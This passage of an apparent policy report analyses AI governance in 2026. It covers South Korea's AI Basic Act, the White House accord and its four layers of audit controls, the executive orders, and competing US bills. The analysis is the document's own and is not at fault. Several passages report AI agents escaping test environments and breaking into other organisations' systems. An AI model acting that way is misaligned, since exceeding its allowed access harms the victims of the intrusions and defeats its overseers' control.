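Bae's ministry also enforces the country's main AI law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Lee became president, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the first elimination. Neither Ha nor Bae wrote it, though Lee Hae-min worked on it as a lawmaker. It combines support for the industry with legal duties:

- Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and label its output.
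- Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare, hiring and loans, must manage risks, explain results as far as they can, and provide human oversight.
- Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry.
- Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

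These are binding duties, which the British and American plans lack, but the penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won. A company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

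Industry wanted the delay. In a survey of 101 AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, an industry support group, only 2% had a plan for complying. Founders complained that the definition of high-impact AI was vague, and some worried that the labelling rules would put customers off. Civil-society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, argued that the law protects the wrong people. It defines "users" mainly as the hospitals, banks and agencies that buy AI services, so the patients and loan applicants they use AI on have few rights under the law. The groups also objected that the law, unlike the EU's AI Act, bans no uses of AI outright.

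When the law took effect, officials said that no existing model met the criteria for the frontier safety duties. The state's own programme could soon produce one that does. If each of the 10,000 new chips can do 10 quadrillion operations a second, and training uses a third of that capacity, the chips would together do about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁶ operations in 35 days. The ministry would then receive safety reports from a partly state-owned company on a model that the ministry had paid for.

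## The White House AI accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main American agreement on AI safety that year. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reportedly wrote the first draft. He has no full-time government job, unlike Ha Jung-woo and Bae Kyung-hoon, who took such jobs before they ran South Korea's AI policy. The companies promise to control and audit their frontier models, but no law enforces the promise. In the six months before the accord, several of the same executives advised the White House and helped to delay an order on AI oversight.

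### The president's science council

In March 2026 Trump named 13 members to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, nearly all of them technology executives or investors. The news site The Key Executives lists seven:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle
- Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google
- Michael Dell of Dell Technologies
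- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz

Catz had also served on Eric Schmidt's commission. Trump left Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman off the advisory council (Goldman 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). David Sacks, who gave up his post as AI czar that month, became co-chair with Michael Kratsios.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to the council, but it doesn't cover a member privately asking an official to drop an order or sending other executives a draft. Zuckerberg reportedly did both within six months of joining.

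### The shelved order and its replacement

Trump was due to sign an executive order on powerful AI models on 21 May. It would have created some oversight of new models but no licensing system. The White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing, but Trump rejected the order hours beforehand. According to Semafor, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call it off, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to develop faster.

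Semafor attributed this account to an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter" and its report that OpenAI supported the order to one such person. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, also mentions reports that Sacks had raised concerns, though these may come from the same sources. The president said on the record that he was worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since anyone who wanted to stop the order would probably have made that argument to him.

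Trump signed a replacement on 2 June, this time in private. It has four main parts:

1. Federal agencies must strengthen their own systems against AI-enabled cyberattacks and help state and local authorities get defensive tools.
2. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security must develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
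3. By 1 August the government had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early. The government helps to choose those partners.
4. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

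Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the second and third parts, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the deadline and the attorney general's instructions. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

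BGR calls the June order a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. The executives gained a 12-day delay on both accounts, and also a weaker order if BGR is right. Either way, the order gave the government a real, though voluntary, way to examine models before release, which the accord does not provide.

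### The weeks before the accord

Over the summer, AI agents from several companies got out of their test environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed four such cases by mid-September, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents.

Industry leaders disagreed about what to do next. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, but Zuckerberg distanced Meta from that idea. Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's models before release (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*). Amazon asked for "rigorous testing" and safeguards (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*).

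Administration figures were more united. In mid-September Sacks argued that developers were responsible for the safety of their own technology and that public fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A week before the accord, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the laboratories that the government "cannot absolve you of responsibility", according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). He did not want the government to shield the companies from liability. This is a serious argument against official approval of models, because a company whose model has passed a government test can point to the test when something goes wrong.

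The White House already leaned towards self-regulation before Zuckerberg offered it a text, so his influence was probably greatest on the form that self-regulation took.

### How the accord came about

*Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) summarises accounts of the drafting from Semafor and Politico. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the accord. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the executives could take to their next meeting with Trump, and sent round a draft before the lunch at which they signed. Huang helped to win over the other guests.

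| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The idea came from Zuckerberg's talk with Johnson | Semafor had one anonymous source and two others who confirmed the story; Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting |
| Zuckerberg wrote and circulated the draft | The same reports; Politico's sources called him the chief architect |
| Huang gathered support | Semafor's account |
| Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text | Two of Politico's five sources |
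| Johnson had wanted such a meeting for weeks | Johnson, on the record |
| Six companies signed | The document, which Trump published |

Semafor's three sources may be among Politico's five, so the story rests on five to eight people. Meta declined to comment to Politico. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson says he had urged the meeting for weeks, but he doesn't mention the dinner or say who drafted the document. So the meeting doesn't seem to have been Zuckerberg's idea, even if the document was.

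The evidence of authorship is stronger for the accord than for most cases in this report. Robin Li's proposal resembles parts of later Chinese plans, but no official or witness has linked the two. By contrast, several people who knew about the meeting told reporters that Zuckerberg had written the accord. But they were anonymous and may have had their own reasons for giving him the credit or the blame. Without the draft, outsiders can't tell which clauses he wrote and which the officials added.

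Meta had a clear stake in the result because it has spent heavily to catch up with the leading laboratories, and a slowdown could have hurt it far more than an audit. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company that trains large models, which gave Huang a similar reason to prefer controls that allow training to continue. These interests don't prove that either man wrote or promoted the accord for that reason, since both may believe that auditing is the better safeguard.

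### Who signed and who didn't

Trump signed the accord with Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk for his company xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The executives' companies had disagreed in public about slowing down and, in May, about the shelved order. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which is why the accord's title refers to super intelligence.

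Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Opposition to safeguards does not easily explain Amazon's absence from the accord, given its statement 11 days earlier. Both companies had signed an earlier set of voluntary commitments that President Biden's White House announced in July 2023. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models and run much of the cloud computing that other developers use, so the accord leaves out two of the industry's most important companies.

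### Four layers of control

A report by the Indian news agency ANI, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), quotes or paraphrases most of the text. The accord has four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
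2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses the same controls independently.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The last part of the accord acknowledges that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

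Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that Pichai compared the arrangement to the financial controls at large companies. Financial auditing has nearly the same layers. Congress made those layers compulsory for listed companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

| | Financial audit of a large listed US company | AI audit under the accord |
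| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the duty | Federal law | A promise |
| Standard the auditor applies | Set by a public oversight board | Not specified |
| Who picks the auditor | A committee of the company's board | The company, as far as the text shows |
| Who checks the auditor | The public oversight board | Nobody |
| What the public sees | The auditor's opinion, every year | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
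| Penalties | Fines, and prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts | None |

The accord appears to let companies choose their own auditors, as they do in finance. Its more serious gaps are that nobody inspects the AI auditors and nobody has to publish what they find. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted both the apparent freedom to choose evaluators and the lack of a duty to publish. The accord also sets no deadline, so a company could spend years setting up its four layers without breaking its commitment.

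### Other gaps in the text

The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. In this respect it is weaker than the commitments Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below thresholds they had set. The White House accord is firmer on outside assessment and the board's role, but it includes neither the thresholds nor the duty to publish.

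The ban on hacking covers only "unintended" access. It would apply to the summer's break-ins, assuming the companies didn't intend them, but not to what a company deliberately builds a model to do, such as finding security holes for a government customer.

The fourth layer depends on directors who can stand up to the chief executive. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so he can in effect choose the directors who would receive the auditors' reports. An independent committee therefore offers much less protection at Meta than at a company where no single shareholder controls the vote.

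The accord also gives the government no duties, although the president signed it. No agency receives the audits or is told about failed ones. The June order at least lets officials examine a model if its developer agrees.

### Defenders and critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to the Associated Press report *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets this as treating the matter as settled. Investors and founders at a later technology event in San Francisco were just as pleased, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

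Zuckerberg claimed less, telling reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". Amodei also called it a start, but he added that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was still under discussion. They probably meant different things, since a start implied to Amodei that stronger measures should follow, and Zuckerberg had just rejected the slowdown Amodei wanted.

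The best argument for the accord is that Congress hadn't produced anything better. Johnson recalled that a House task force had worked on AI for most of 2024, and that rapid technical change had since made much of its work obsolete. Six competing companies agreed on a text within about a week. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the framework as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI open.

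A public promise can also carry some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has punished firms for breaking their own privacy promises. If a signatory advertised its four layers but didn't have them, the FTC could try to bring a similar case, though the accord's vague wording would make it hard to win.

Khanna (2026), a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, objected that the pledge had no penalties or timeline, and wrote that "you cannot trust tech billionaires to self-police and write the rules". He added that the country does not let airlines certify their own planes and grade each other. He is right about the penalties and the timeline, but having companies grade each other was Musk's idea and is not in the accord. American regulators also do let aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out much of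 the certification work. Congress tightened that system in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. This history supports Khanna's main point better than his analogy does, because it shows what can happen when self-certification is weakly supervised.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, had made a similar argument two weeks before the signing. In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), he wrote that voluntary commitments are a start but that real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

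### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. By 4 October he had announced a Super Intelligence Force instead, or perhaps as the same thing under a new name. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists its four leaders:

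| Leader | Government post | Earlier career |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer; chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Government lawyer; solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's head of research and technology | Chief business officer of Uber |
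| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz |

Two of the four are former technology executives or investors, though as full-time officials they face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than Sacks did. Clayton's background is also relevant because the agency he used to run supervises the financial audits that Pichai took as his model. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members of the Force.

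The Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and had no budget or legal authority when he announced it. Coordinating is a much weaker role than overseeing the companies, and the announcement did not give the Force the right to see any audit.

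Ferguson has more power in his other job. His commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over the agents that escaped from their tests. He was at the White House when the companies signed the accord. An official who can legally demand documents can learn more than a coordinator who has to ask for them. But the investigation could also make other evaluators wary of examining dangerous models, which would weaken the accord's third layer.

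### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

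There is only weak evidence that the accord led to these arrangements, although they match its third layer and came within two months of it. METR had investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in August, well before the lunch. Both companies were under pressure from the summer's incidents and the FTC investigation, and Anthropic had been arguing for stronger safeguards throughout. The agreements also go beyond the accord, which has no provision for publication or for evaluators inside the company. The accord may have made the decisions easier or faster, but the two companies probably had enough reason to act without it.

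Meta, Google and xAI showed less interest in outside evaluators before the accord, so if they appointed some with similar access, that would be better evidence that the accord had some effect. The Force is easier to link to the accord, since Trump promised an overseer at the same event, but public alarm over the break-ins could have led him to create it anyway.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Like Zuckerberg's company, Anthropic was drafting policy that autumn. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill then before Congress. They objected that it would not require the people who evaluate models to have a licence, that the government could block a model only by showing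 a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the bill would override some state laws.

The third point was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had in 2025 opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Replacing some state laws with a federal one differs from banning state rules without replacing them, but critics feared the change would benefit companies more than the public. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

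Anthropic had a conflict of interest, as it was drafting rules for itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its bill was still stricter than the accord. A company that signed the accord can ignore a bad audit, but under Anthropic's bill a court could stop the release of a dangerous model.

Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by early December, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them.

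| Text | Who put it forward | Outside checks | Can the government stop a model? | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The accord | Zuckerberg, reportedly, with changes by Huang and officials | Evaluators that the company appears free to choose | No | No effect |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Evaluators without a licence | Yes, if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to revise this |
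| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations under the new regulator | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Evaluations under the new regulator | Yes, and advanced models need approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |

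Anthropic's draft and Schiff's bill differ mainly in who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model, so the model stays unreleased while the decision is pending. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to gather evidence and persuade a court that disaster was close. That could be nearly impossible before release, because the people who know most about the model work for the developer. Anthropic could reply that a regulator with a general veto might block harmless models or use its power for political ends. The White House's sudden freeze of Anthropic's own models in June gives that worry some support.

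The bills also have weaknesses. Trahan's revised text sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. That delay gives the accord's defenders a reasonable argument for a voluntary agreement in the meantime, provided that companies carry it out.

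None of the three was law by 4 December. The executives had signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, when industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). If Congress takes up a bill, the companies can argue that the accord already covers the problem, and legislators can point to the clause in which the companies accepted that the accord's steps might become law.

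Somebody leaked Anthropic's bill while it was still a draft, so outsiders could object to it, and Anthropic agreed to change it. Zuckerberg's draft went to other executives and officials, and the public saw the text only after Trump had signed it.
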